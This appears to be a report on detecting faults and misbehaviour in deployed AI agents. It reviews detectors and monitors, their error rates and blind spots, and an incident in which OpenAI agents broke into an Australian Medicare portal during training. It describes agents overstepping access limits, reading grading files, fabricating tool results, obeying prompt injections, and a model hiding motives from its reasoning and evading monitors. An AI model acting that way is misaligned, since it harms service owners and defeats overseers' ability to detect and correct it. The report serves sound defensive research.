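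## Experiments that detect misbehaviour from tool calls

Microsoft publishes no error rates for its agent detections, but researchers have measured error rates for experimental detectors. They know which experimental runs went wrong, so they can count both misses and false alarms. These detectors examine an agent's tool calls, or the operations of the programs it starts, but not its reasoning. They are the closest experimental match to access-level monitoring, although most use more data than an access record contains.

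### What researchers log and look for

Wang and colleagues sort the 90 studies in their survey by main contribution. Sixteen concern logging and 27 concern structuring, which turns raw logs into a common format, a summary or a graph. The other 47 concern mining, which means drawing conclusions from the logs.

Wang and colleagues compare 16 logging approaches by where they observe the agent, what they record and how they capture it. An approach may observe a whole run, single calls to models and tools, or messages between agents and other components. Three of the approaches record permissions. One links each action at a shared gateway to the delegation behind it, another keeps access attributes with the names of the sending and receiving agents, and the third keeps an agent's identity and earlier actions so that a policy can take them into account. Two others record reasoning, but none of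 the 16 records both permissions and reasoning.

The mining studies have four aims:

| Aim | Studies | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Failure diagnosis | 16 | Which step or agent caused a known failure? |
| Execution assessment | 13 | How well did the agent work, and did it meet the requirements? |
| Trustworthiness assessment | 9 | How does the agent behave under attack, and does it leak private data? |
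| Anomaly detection | 9 | Did anything go wrong in this run? |

Operators watching access records are usually looking for anomalies. Three of the nine anomaly detection studies use measurable signals, such as timing or the order of calls. One of these three looks for loops by checking both for repeated call patterns and for how similar the repeated content is, which might catch a session that reads the same travel policy 300 times. In the other six, a language model judges the run in context.

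### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that combines the two methods. It is designed for logs from a gateway between an agent and its tools, because companies often can't obtain an agent's prompts or reasoning. The gateway records each tool's input and response and the order of the calls.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords and sends the ones that fit the patient's description to a triage tool. The triage tool recommends departments, and the agent then fetches a visit checklist from each of them. TraceAegis learns this workflow from normal runs and checks new runs against it:

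1. *Sort the tools into levels.* An algorithm starts from the earliest position of each tool in any normal run and adjusts the levels until they fit all the runs. The keyword tool ends up on level 1, the triage tool on level 2 and the department checklists on level 3. The checklists share a level because their order can vary. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may get the orthopedics checklist before or after the psychiatry one.
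2. *Split each run into units.* A run that fetches both checklists becomes two sequences, one ending in orthopedics and one in psychiatry.
3. *Extract a rule from each unit.* A language model turns a sequence into a condition and an action, such as "knee pain leads to orthopedics".
4. *Merge similar rules.* If another run sent a patient with arm pain to orthopedics, the merged rule allows knee pain or arm pain.
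5. *Check new runs.* TraceAegis flags a run if it contains a sequence that never occurred in the normal runs. If the sequence is familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions fit the rule.

For the expense assistant, a normal unit might be reading the travel policy and then filing the expense. TraceAegis would flag an expense filed without first reading the policy, because the order is wrong, and a hotel bill filed as a meal, because the content is wrong.

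The content check counts two sets of conditions as a match if they have at least one similar item, and extra items don't count against the run. This prevents false alarms when a patient says "chest discomfort" instead of "chest pain", but it could also let through a call that adds one wrong item to several right ones.

### Results for two test agents

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the triage agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent.

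Half of the abnormal runs had *unfamiliar sequences* of tool calls. The researchers produced these by giving the agent tasks outside its purpose, such as searching the disk for sensitive files, or by putting malicious instructions in a tool's response. The other half had *familiar sequences with wrong content*. For example, the triage tool recommended psychiatry for back pain, or a user told the purchasing agent to send a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division. In the log, these runs resemble hallucination or faulty reasoning, but the researchers induced the errors from outside.

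For comparison, they had five language models judge the runs without TraceAegis. They report no false-positive rates, but their precision and accuracy figures imply that each test included about 300 normal runs. The last column of this table follows from that number. It shows the two models that Liu and colleagues rated highest:

| Agent | Detector | Recall (share of abnormal runs caught) | Precision | Normal runs flagged, of 300 |
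|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 77.7% | 94.0% | 15 |
| Triage | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 96.7% | 10 |
| Triage | GPT-OSS-120B alone | 77.7% | 97.5% | 6 |
| Triage | TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 92.7% | 23 |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 75.7% | 95.0% | 12 |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 93.3% | 93.0% | 21 |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B alone | 49.0% | 95.5% | 7 |
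| Purchasing | TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 94.0% | 18 |

TraceAegis caught many more abnormal runs than the models did alone, but in three of these four comparisons it also flagged more normal ones. The choice of model matters a great deal, with the implied false-positive rate of TraceAegis ranging from 1 percent (Gemini 2.0 Flash, purchasing) to 36 percent (Gemma 3 27B, triage) across all five models and both agents.

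TraceAegis caught all 150 of the purchasing agent's unfamiliar sequences with every model. It missed 20 to 86 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, depending on the model. The triage agent's content errors were easier to catch. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis missed two of them and nine unfamiliar sequences.

When Liu and colleagues removed the levels from the triage test with DeepSeek-V3, the number of normal runs flagged rose from 10 to about 146. Without levels, the language model had to write rules for whole runs, and one of these rules mixed up visits to gynecology, gastroenterology and oncology.

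Some of the success may come from how the researchers made the abnormal runs. The triage agent's normal runs averaged 4.7 calls, compared with 3.4 for runs with unfamiliar sequences and 6.6 for runs with wrong content. A detector could therefore identify some abnormal runs by length alone, but a real fault might not change the length.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis during an internal attack exercise at a technology company, on an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code. In one attack, the testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent retrieved. The agent then wrote its report before checking its findings in a running program, when it should have checked them first. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted sequence anomalies (94 percent). Liu and colleagues don't report how many normal runs it flagged in this exercise, so the result doesn't show how much work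 the alerts would create for an operator.

### Tool names without their contents

TraceAegis depends on the arguments and responses of tool calls, which many access logs omit. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested several detectors that use little more than tool names, argument counts and response lengths, which is close to what an access record contains.

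These detectors were trained on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. In some of the runs, text in a tool's response hijacks the agent. One detector combined the number of calls to each tool with ten other measures, such as the length of the run and the share of calls that write data. Its AUROC was 0.879, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

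Abbasi and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 80 percent of the hijacked runs in the training data. If 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6 percent of its alerts would be correct, or about one in 13. If it also caught 80 percent of new hijacks, this precision would mean that it flagged roughly 20 percent of harmless sessions. Precision varied from 3.9 to 11.7 percent when only the share of harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks was changed.

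A detector that uses the text of calls and responses can do much better on familiar data. *DriftNet* (2026) reports 12 missed attacks and 14 false alarms in 1,722 test runs. Abbasi and colleagues report that 45 percent of the runs in that test were attacked, which implies a recall of about 98.5 percent and a false-positive rate of about 1.5 percent. The two studies didn't use identical test sets, so the gap between their results doesn't show exactly how much the text helps.

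Eleven of the 12 attacks that DriftNet missed were delayed or partial hijacks, in which one or two steps of an otherwise normal run are corrupted. In nine of the 12, the tool response labeled as the source of the attack contained no legible instruction.

### Rules for system calls

Tool-call logs can also omit what happens after a call. If an agent runs a script that reads a private key and uploads it, the log may contain only the command that started the script. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to another computer.

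Their security test needs no baseline. It uses fixed rules against four types of action:

- reading passwords, keys and other secrets;
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace;
- running programs from untrusted locations or gaining extra privileges;
- contacting hosts that are not on an approved list.

The experiment used five attacks from a benchmark of malicious "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. The attacks covered data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. Each ran five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs in all.

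The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. It raised no alert in the other 32 runs. This result is promising, but the sample is so small that a detector flagging 9 percent of harmless runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no alert.

All four misses were backdoor runs. The script added an attacker's server to the settings file of Git, a program for managing code, so that the agent might later send code there. The agent had permission to change the file and never contacted the server during the run. Operators face the same problem with access records when a permitted change does no harm until later.

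Bühler and colleagues also looked for odd behavior in runs with no attacker. They ran 77 tasks three times with each of three language models and summarized every run by the commands, files and hosts the agent used. Two of the researchers inspected the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations, including six in which the agent read the files used to grade its work. In 15, the agent reached the result without using the guidance supplied for the task. The researchers made these judgments by hand, so the study gives no detection rate for such behavior.

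To help them, AgentSpy calculated how similar the runs were. For each type of resource, it converts the counts into shares and compares two runs, *a* and *b*:

similarity = sum of the smaller shares ÷ sum of the larger shares

The result is 1 if both runs use the same resources in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. The overall score is the average of the results for commands, files and hosts.

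An operator could apply the formula to the types of action in access records. Suppose a normal session of the expense assistant has four policy lookups, four reads of old expenses and two filings, which gives shares of 40, 40 and 20 percent. The hidden instruction in the hotel invoice adds 140 reads, and the shares become about 3, 96 and 1 percent. The similarity of the two sessions is then 44 ÷ 156, or 0.28. The formula would miss a session that repeats all ten normal calls 30 times, because the shares stay the same and the similarity is 1, so the operator would also need to count calls.

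### Rare attacks, new tools and new test data

Faulty sessions are much rarer in real use than in these experiments. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agent runs, including those of TraceAegis and DriftNet. In test sets that contained both harmless and abnormal runs, 16 to 86 percent of the runs were abnormal. None of the evaluations varied this share.

For the triage agent, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 96.7 percent when half the runs were abnormal. If 2 percent of runs were abnormal and error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 37 percent and DriftNet's would be about 58 percent.

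The error rates may also change as agents get new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measured the share of tool calls in the test data that used tools also present in the training data. When this share fell to around 50 percent, lower-ranked detectors began to overtake higher-ranked ones, and below that the order reversed. For one detector, which processes tool names in sequence, this happened because it treats every unfamiliar tool as "unknown". Its training data contained no "unknown" tools, so its response to them was essentially arbitrary. Replacing 20 percent of the tool names in the training data with "unknown" removed the reversal for this detector. A company that often gives its agent new tools could train its detector in the same way.

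Changing the test set reduced performance more. Abbasi and colleagues applied the detectors trained on AgentDrift to recorded runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark for attacks on agents. Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift. None of the detectors did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, although one had reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. In both benchmarks, attacked runs have superficial marks, such as fixed attack phrases, and a detector can learn these instead of the behaviour that matters.

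AlignmentCheck, a monitor that needs no training on either benchmark, did transfer. It uses a language model to classify whether the agent's latest call serves a goal the user didn't set, based on the user's request and the agent's calls with their arguments. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. But if 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, only 9.6 percent of its alerts would be correct with an openly available model and the monitor's standard decision rule. AlignmentCheck also needs the user's request, which access records don't contain.

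A detector's false-positive rate can differ sharply between types of data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that search text for injected instructions. One, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages but 30.1 percent of harmless tool responses in AgentDojo, where it would have stopped 69.1 percent of tasks. Another, Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the same responses. Before relying on a published rate, an operator should run the detector on a few weeks of the agent's own records and count the alerts.

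### What remains without arguments and responses

If the log left out arguments and responses, TraceAegis could still check the order of calls, as long as each record had a session identifier. The operator would also need records from every service the agent uses. A gateway can record all the agent's calls, but the expense system's log doesn't show whether the assistant first looked up a hotel booking elsewhere.

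The content check would no longer work. In the triage example, a patient with back pain and a patient with depression could both get the psychiatry checklist, and the two runs would leave the same log entries. Half of Liu and colleagues' abnormal runs had familiar sequences with wrong content, so recall could fall from over 90 percent to about 50 percent.

Liu and colleagues tested a version without the summarized content rules, and its recall for the triage agent was still 91.7 percent with DeepSeek-V3. This result doesn't show that the order of calls is enough to detect abnormal runs. That version caught about 275 of the 300 abnormal runs, so it must have caught at least 125 of the 150 with familiar call sequences. It could hardly have done this from the order alone, and the language model probably still had the calls' arguments and responses.

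A company could log a few arguments to recover part of the content check. For the expense assistant, the category and the type of receipt would be enough to find a hotel bill filed as a meal. This works best when an argument has few possible values, as with the triage agent's 18 departments. If an agent pays thousands of suppliers, a rule learned from past payments will flag every new supplier.

The order of calls is also less informative for agents with varied work. The triage agent follows the same few steps for every patient, but a general office assistant may do something new each day. Records differ even between runs of the same task. In Bühler and colleagues' experiment, three such runs by GPT-5.6 Terra had an average similarity of only 0.60, while sets that included runs of a very different task averaged 0.30. An operator can therefore use similarity to find sessions worth inspecting,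 but a low score is weak evidence of a fault.

### No test across a client's users

None of these experiments groups records by client identifier across many users. TraceAegis learns its rules from many runs of one agent but judges each new run separately. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors score one finished session at a time. Bühler and colleagues compare repeated runs of a task, but not the work that one agent does for different people.

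The surveys of the field don't fill the gap. Abbasi and colleagues looked for detectors that score single steps or whole runs. Wang and colleagues describe no study that groups records by client, and their criteria for comparing mining studies don't include the number of users. The closest method in their survey compares repeated runs of the same task to find the agent or action most associated with failure. It starts from a failure someone has already noticed, whereas an operator wants to find out when the expense assistant has begun filing duplicates.

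The argument for pooling a client's records is based on calculation. If an update causes 40 similar errors a day among 400 users, the pattern should be easier to find in the pooled log. However, no experiment here has measured how long it takes to find such a pattern or how many false alerts come first.

Researchers could test audit-log monitoring with existing tools. They could run one agent for several hundred simulated users, keep only the fields of an access record, and introduce a fault that affects one call in 500. The simulation would also need harmless updates and month-end peaks. Some of the faults should be the model's own errors. The error rates for TraceAegis, DriftNet and AgentSpy come from tests in which the researchers or the benchmark's designers planted the faults, so those rates don't show how well a detector catches an agent that invents a cost center unprompted.

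## Experiments that compare action records with reasoning records

TraceAegis, AgentSpy and similar detectors don't use the agent's reasoning. Other experiments measure how much a monitor gains from seeing it. The monitor in these experiments is a language model that reads the record of a run and judges what the agent did. Even an "action-only" monitor gets far more information than an access record contains:

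| Monitor | Task or prompt | Tool calls | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access-level | No | Action, resource and decision only | No |
| Action-only | Yes | Yes, with arguments and results | No |
| Reasoning-only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full-context | Yes | Yes, with arguments and results | Yes |

### Detection with and without reasoning

Earlier work, including OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, had suggested that written reasoning makes cheating and hidden goals easier to detect. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measures how much it helps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave each agent one of six main tasks, such as finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, and one of nine side tasks to complete discreetly, such as installing software with a known security flaw.

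The monitor received the main task and the transcript but not the side task, and estimated the probability that the agent had pursued some other aim. METR set the alert threshold so that each monitor flagged 5 percent of innocent runs. It then averaged the catch rates of several monitors, counting only runs in which the agent had completed the side task:

| Agent | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning |
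|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 72% | 78% |

The two agents' results aren't directly comparable, because they come from different sets of runs. METR also had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may be why the gain was smaller. An operator who buys access to a model may also get only summaries.

These figures include a July 2026 correction. The page's summary still gives the gain for GPT-5 as more than 50 percentage points, but the corrected gain is 28 points. The thresholds are also noisy because, even with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine where the threshold falls.

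Even with the extra detection, most alerts can still be false when faulty sessions are rare. Suppose 8 of the expense assistant's 400 daily sessions are faulty, and a monitor performs as it did on GPT-5. It raises about 20 false alerts a day with or without access to the reasoning, because the threshold fixes the false-alert rate. Without the reasoning, it catches about four faulty sessions, and 18 percent of its alerts are correct. With the reasoning, it catches about six, and 25 percent are correct.

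METR's setup resembles a jailbreak or prompt injection because the agent follows an instruction that the monitor can't see. An operator with full traces can see such an instruction. For example, the trace of the hotel invoice attack contains the hidden text itself, which is stronger evidence than anything the assistant writes about it.

The strongest monitors caught nearly every run with a long, conspicuous side task. They did worse when the agent could do most of the work in its reasoning and write down only a short answer. Monitors also often noticed an odd action but didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag. More data doesn't fix that error, though a better prompt or a more capable monitor might.

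OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares all three kinds of monitor on newer models, using a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. There are three types of test:

- *Intervention tests* change something in the agent's input, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- *Process tests* use problems with few valid solutions and ask which steps the agent took.
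- *Outcome tests* ask about a property that researchers can measure independently, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

Only the outcome tests measure whether a monitor detects misconduct. The intervention tests are still relevant to an operator who wants to know whether text in an invoice changed what the assistant did.

OpenAI scores the monitors by g-mean², which is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate (the share of negative cases that the monitor clears). A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. On this scale, METR's monitors would score 0.52 × 0.95 = 0.49 for GPT-5 without reasoning and 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 with it.

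OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol monitored agents substantially better when given their reasoning, with or without their actions, than when given only their actions. Guan and colleagues had earlier found the same, and also that monitoring generally improves as the agent writes longer reasoning.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same ranking for looped models, which process each input through the same layers several times. The "actions" in its examples are final answers, which can include explanations that access records never contain. When the model used more loops, some answers became shorter or left out these explanations, so the action-only monitor had less evidence.

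Reasoning records matter least when an action is obviously harmful. According to OpenAI, an action-only monitor would raise an alert for many highly destructive actions. The hard cases are those where a deliberate act looks like an honest mistake. If an agent does poor work on a safety test, its actions alone don't show whether it lacked the skill or held back. Likewise, an assistant could file two claims for one train ticket because it misread a timeout or because an employee persuaded it to claim twice.

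### When the reasoning text omits the cause

A model's written reasoning may not match what drove its action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its reasoning text contains.

Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor, and more often almost none, which leaves out evidence a monitor needs. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length from the two models.

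It remained in tests on destructive actions and in one set of health questions. There, a change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of the change. This is a more serious problem for an investigator than missing text. For example, if an employee tells the assistant that her manager is impatient, and the assistant then approves a doubtful expense with a paragraph about travel policy, that paragraph might persuade a reviewer who would have kept looking if the reasoning had been blank.

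When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, the model completed a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could. An empty reasoning field is therefore poor evidence that a step was simple, and it leaves the operator with only the agent's actions to monitor.

Action-only monitoring worked somewhat better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference reflects a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them in some tests. OpenAI attributes other parts to monitor errors and to a case in which Astra hid a violation less well. Access records omit the final answer, so monitoring based on them wouldn't benefit from the improvement.

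The worst results come from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection and it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and its other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI still uses full-context monitoring for all of Astra's tool use. It cautions that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident in detecting many forms of misbehavior.

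An operator can use access records to check the claims an assistant makes in its reasoning text about its actions, but not about its motives. If the assistant writes that it looked up the cost center in the travel booking, the booking system's log should contain a read by that session. If the log has no such entry, and the booking wasn't already in the assistant's context, the statement is probably false.

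### Finding the faulty step

Honest errors need a different kind of test, because the agent has no hidden aim for the monitor to find. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to read the log of a failed run and identify the agent and the step responsible. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

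Suppose the expense assistant misreads a receipt in step 3, files the wrong amount in step 5 and tells the employee in step 6 that all went well. The decisive error occurs in step 3, but the expense system's access record contains only step 5.

The Who&When dataset has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and researchers built the other by hand. Three experts split the logs, discussed every label they were unsure of, and then checked one another's work until they agreed. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 percent of the labels.

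A judge that read the whole log at once was best at naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5 percent. The best average accuracy for naming the step was 14.2 percent, from a judge that read the log step by step and stopped at the first mistake it saw.

Later methods have done much better on the same data. The GPT-4o judges in this table didn't know the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step |
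|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log, GPT-4o (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Step by step, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| FALAT (2026) | 68.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The last two rows come from *FALAT* (2026), which searches a run by following the dependencies between steps, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which also supplies the row above them. In 2025, both GPT-4o methods did worse than random choice at finding the step in the generated systems. Much of the progress since then seems to come from better models, because Opus 5 reaches 42.4 percent by reading step by step. On the hand-built system, even the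 best methods miss the exact step in about seven of ten runs. Judging by the percentages, this part of the data has only about 58 runs, so one run changes the accuracy by nearly two points.

Naming the agent at fault is much easier than naming the step. In the hand-built system's runs, GPT-4o named the right agent 59.8 percent of the time but the right step only 6.9 percent of the time, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). A judge can therefore blame the right agent for the wrong reason. The expense assistant works mostly as a single agent, so naming the agent provides almost no information, and the developer needs to know the step.

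Errors are harder to locate in long runs. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy at finding the responsible step fell to near zero for all three of their methods in logs of 93 to 130 steps. In *AgentHallu* (2026), where judges had to find the step responsible for a hallucination, GPT-5 succeeded in 40.3 percent of runs with at most five steps but only 23.9 percent of runs with 11 or more.

Some of the difficulty may lie in the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies that argue that looking for a single faulty step is a mistake in many runs. It also argues that researchers should compare a judge with a simple guess based on where the labeled step usually falls in the log. The TRAIL dataset also casts doubt on single causes. According to *CatchBench* (2026), TRAIL contains 148 runs in which human annotators marked 841 errors,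 or between five and six per run on average.

Who&When Pro, a larger successor, avoids labeling after the fact. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. As in the detector tests, though, planted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

An operator can apply the same logic to a real failure. Wang and colleagues describe a method called DoVer, which changes the suspected step and reruns the rest of the task. If the company replaces the misread €1,840 with €184 in a test copy of the expense system and the filing is then correct, the misreading caused the error. This evidence is much stronger than a judge's opinion, but it requires the full trace and a safe place to run the task.

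All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested were often wrong about single runs, but when the results were pooled across the hand-built system's runs, each method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. Pooling might also help an operator who groups failures by client identifier. A judge that misdiagnoses many single sessions could still identify the tool or instruction behind most of the failures, unless it made the same mistake every time.

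These tests also begin with a known failure, whereas a payment to the wrong supplier may go unnoticed for weeks.

### Invented tools, arguments and results

A service can help reveal a hallucination by rejecting the call, but how often it does depends on what the agent invents. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts these errors by where software can catch them. A check against the list of available tools catches a tool that doesn't exist, an undeclared argument or a value of the wrong type, but not arguments meant for another tool that happen to fit. If the expense assistant confuses "create expense" with "create travel advance", and both take an employee, a date and an amount, the call goes through.

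The largest count comes from *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent called SWE-agent. The researchers classed a call as hallucinated if it relied on something that wasn't true of the agent's environment, such as a file that didn't exist. They found 9,595 such calls among 120,801, or 7.9 percent, and 43.9 percent of the runs contained at least one. About four-fifths of the runs had failed their task, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. Among the successful runs, 32.3 percent contained at least one.

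Shan and colleagues found candidates by searching for error messages, so every hallucination they counted produced a visible failure. Their figures can't be used to calculate what share of all hallucinations cause visible failures. An outside service would not have seen all the errors, because the agent's own software rejected the command in 4,880 of the 9,595 cases. An operator who relies on a resource server's log would miss such rejections, so the agent's software should report them separately.

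Some invented identifiers produce no error. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that analyzes factory data. Asked about faults at the bonding station, the agent searched for station "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was "S4". The database returned no rows and no error, so the agent concluded that the station had no faults, when it had the most on the line that week.

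In a test with 72 tool calls by Qwen3-32B, Chethan found that the model invented 43 percent of the identifiers. Restricting it to a list of valid identifiers reduced this to zero. The test is small and covers one model. If the database logged the number of rows returned, a run of empty results could serve as a warning.

An agent can also invent a tool's result without calling the tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared the answers of 13 agents with what their tools had returned. Depending on the model, agents reported a tool's result without making any call in 0 to 42.5 percent of runs. Gurram traces much of this to the software around the model, which ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the same message contained a tool call that hadn't run yet. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

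Such an error appears in an access log only as a missing entry. If the assistant tells employee 217 that it has filed her hotel receipt and the expense system has no record of a filing, the claim is false. The operator can detect the false claim by comparing the assistant's messages with the log, but not from the log alone.

Gurram also tested how much harm a plausible but wrong argument does. He changed one argument in the first tool call of a run, such as replacing London with Manchester, and compared the final answer with that of an unchanged run. The error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. The increase was larger, at 44.7 percentage points, in runs where the altered call executed without error.

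Language model judges detected almost none of this effect. On the same pairs of runs, three judges voting together put the increase at only 2.5 points. They had descriptions of the tasks but not the correct answers, so they couldn't check whether a reported temperature belonged to the right city. Gurram's checker instead recomputed what the tools should have returned.

Service errors can also cause hallucinations. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6 and 26 percent of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted faulty data before any retry, so an alert for retry loops would miss it.

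*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents asserted a value, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response said that it had failed. Agents that received a clear failure notice reported it. A company can prevent some hallucinations by having its services return an explicit error instead of an empty or partial result. The access log can then record the error code as well.

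### Matching the failure to the evidence

The table applies these findings to the expense assistant. "Actions" here means access records with the outcome of each call, which contain less information than the action-only monitors received.

| Failure | What actions alone can reveal | What reasoning text can add | What requires outside facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Errors for records or fields that don't exist, and unusually many empty results | An admission that the assistant guessed a cost center, if it wrote one | Whether an accepted cost center or supplier is the right one, which takes the travel booking or purchase order |
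| Faulty reasoning | Repeated filings, loops and steps in an unusual order | The wrong inference, such as "the timeout means the filing failed", and where it began | Whether the inference was wrong, which takes the expense system's list of completed filings |
| Jailbreak | Unusual actions or volumes for one user, but nothing if the action is routine | A repetition of the user's claim that a rule is suspended, although the prompt is better evidence | Whether the company had suspended the rule, and whether a receipt for the taxi ride exists |

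## Incidents, operators' reports and surveys from deployed agents

When an agent misbehaves on a real service, somebody has to notice, whereas the researchers in the experiments already knew which runs had gone wrong. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Both break-ins happened during OpenAI's training and evaluation, so the agents weren't serving customers, but the services they reached were in ordinary use.

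### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI asked an experimental model to answer research questions from published statistics. According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards of public products. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The agent gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

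Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The last date in this table comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Australian Eastern time | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
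| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The breach is public | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the access to 18 June, 84 days before the email. The dates differ because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent entered the portal. Anyone matching OpenAI's records with the portal's would have to correct for the same time difference, so both sides should log times in UTC.

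OpenAI, not Services Australia, discovered the access, and only in a review of old runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says it is better to inform those affected even with partial information. OpenAI sent its email to the agency to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

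### What the portal's logs could have shown

Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect it, Cyprus Mail reports. Neither man described the portal's log entries, so it is unclear whether the portal failed to record the agent's requests, recorded them without anybody checking, or recorded entries that looked like ordinary visits. More detailed logging would address the first problem, an alert rule would address the second, and the third would require information from outside the log.

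The delay could also have destroyed evidence. If the portal had kept its logs for 30 days, Auth0's longest default period, the entries would have been deleted in July, before OpenAI had documented the incident. The available accounts don't include how long Services Australia keeps the portal's logs.

Grouping by client identifier would not have exposed the agent in the portal's log. OpenAI said in its email that the model had not needed a private account or password, so there was no registered client to group by and no user in whose name it acted. The portal could have grouped requests by network address, but this would have identified OpenAI only if somebody knew which addresses its agents used. A signed request, as proposed in Web Bot Auth, would have identified the platform if OpenAI had signed its training traffic.

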